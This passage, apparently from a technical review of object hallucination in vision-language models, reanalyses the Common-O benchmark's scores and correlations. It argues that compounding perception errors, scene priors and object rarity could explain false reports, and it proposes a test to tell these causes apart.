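| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 77.7 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 78.3 | 3.3 |
| PerceptionLM-8B | 84.6 | 1.9 |

On a harder version with 8 to 16 objects per picture, no model scored above about 1%. Ross and colleagues conclude that models see the objects well enough but can't reason across scenes. However, the two columns aren't on the same scale, because small errors in seeing add up when every choice must be right. Suppose a model judges whether an object is in a picture with 80% accuracy, and the list has three objects that are in both pictures and four that are in only one. It correctly selects a shared object only if it is right about both pictures, which has a probability of 0.8², or 0.64. It wrongly selects one of the other four with a probability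 of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. If the errors are independent:

chance of a fully correct answer = 0.64³ × 0.84⁴ ≈ 13%

Llama 4 and GPT-4o did much better than this, so their scores don't prove a separate problem with reasoning. PerceptionLM did much worse. Its developers hadn't trained it on several images at once, so Ross and colleagues joined the two pictures into one.

The models selected at least one wrong object in 53% of cases, which Ross and colleagues count as hallucination. Wrong objects include those that appear in only one of the pictures. Selecting such an object is a false statement about the other picture, but the model may have mixed up the pictures rather than invented the object.

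Ross and colleagues also report that models hallucinate more when a scene contains similar objects, and suggest that models rely on which objects appeared together in training. However, they correlated similarity with accuracy, not with hallucination. For each example, they compared embeddings of the shared objects and used the similarity of the closest pair. The correlations with accuracy ranged from −0.10 to −0.41 over the twelve models with published figures. The number of shared objects could produce some of this correlation, because examples with more shared objects require more correct choices and also have more pairs, so their closest pair tends to be more similar. Similarity also differs from co-occurrence, since an orange resembles a tangerine whether or not the two usually appear together.

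Common-O also contains some evidence that unfamiliar pictures are harder. Most models did worse on the computer-generated pictures, which had less typical backgrounds and object sizes, such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control.

### Which errors to expect

A strong prior over scenes predicts the false reports of sinks in kitchens and caps at baseball games. Such a prior should do little harm when the object is there, and LLaVA-1.5 did recognise 95% of the visible objects in POPEv2. Rarity should mainly cause wrong names and omissions, though it can also cause false reports, as with the ptarmigan in DASH. In ODE, models made more false reports for common pairs and more omissions for unusual ones, which is compatible with both causes.

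More training data should affect the two causes differently. More photographs of ptarmigans in varied places would help a model separate the bird from the mountains. But if nearly all the added photographs of kitchens included a sink, they would strengthen the link between the two, so the model would also need photographs of kitchens without sinks.

A test could separate the causes by asking a model about two absent objects, one common and one rare, that are equally associated with the same scene. It would use photographs from the model's training data as well as new ones. More false reports of the rare object would point to rarity as a cause, and more false reports in the training photographs would point to memory of those images.
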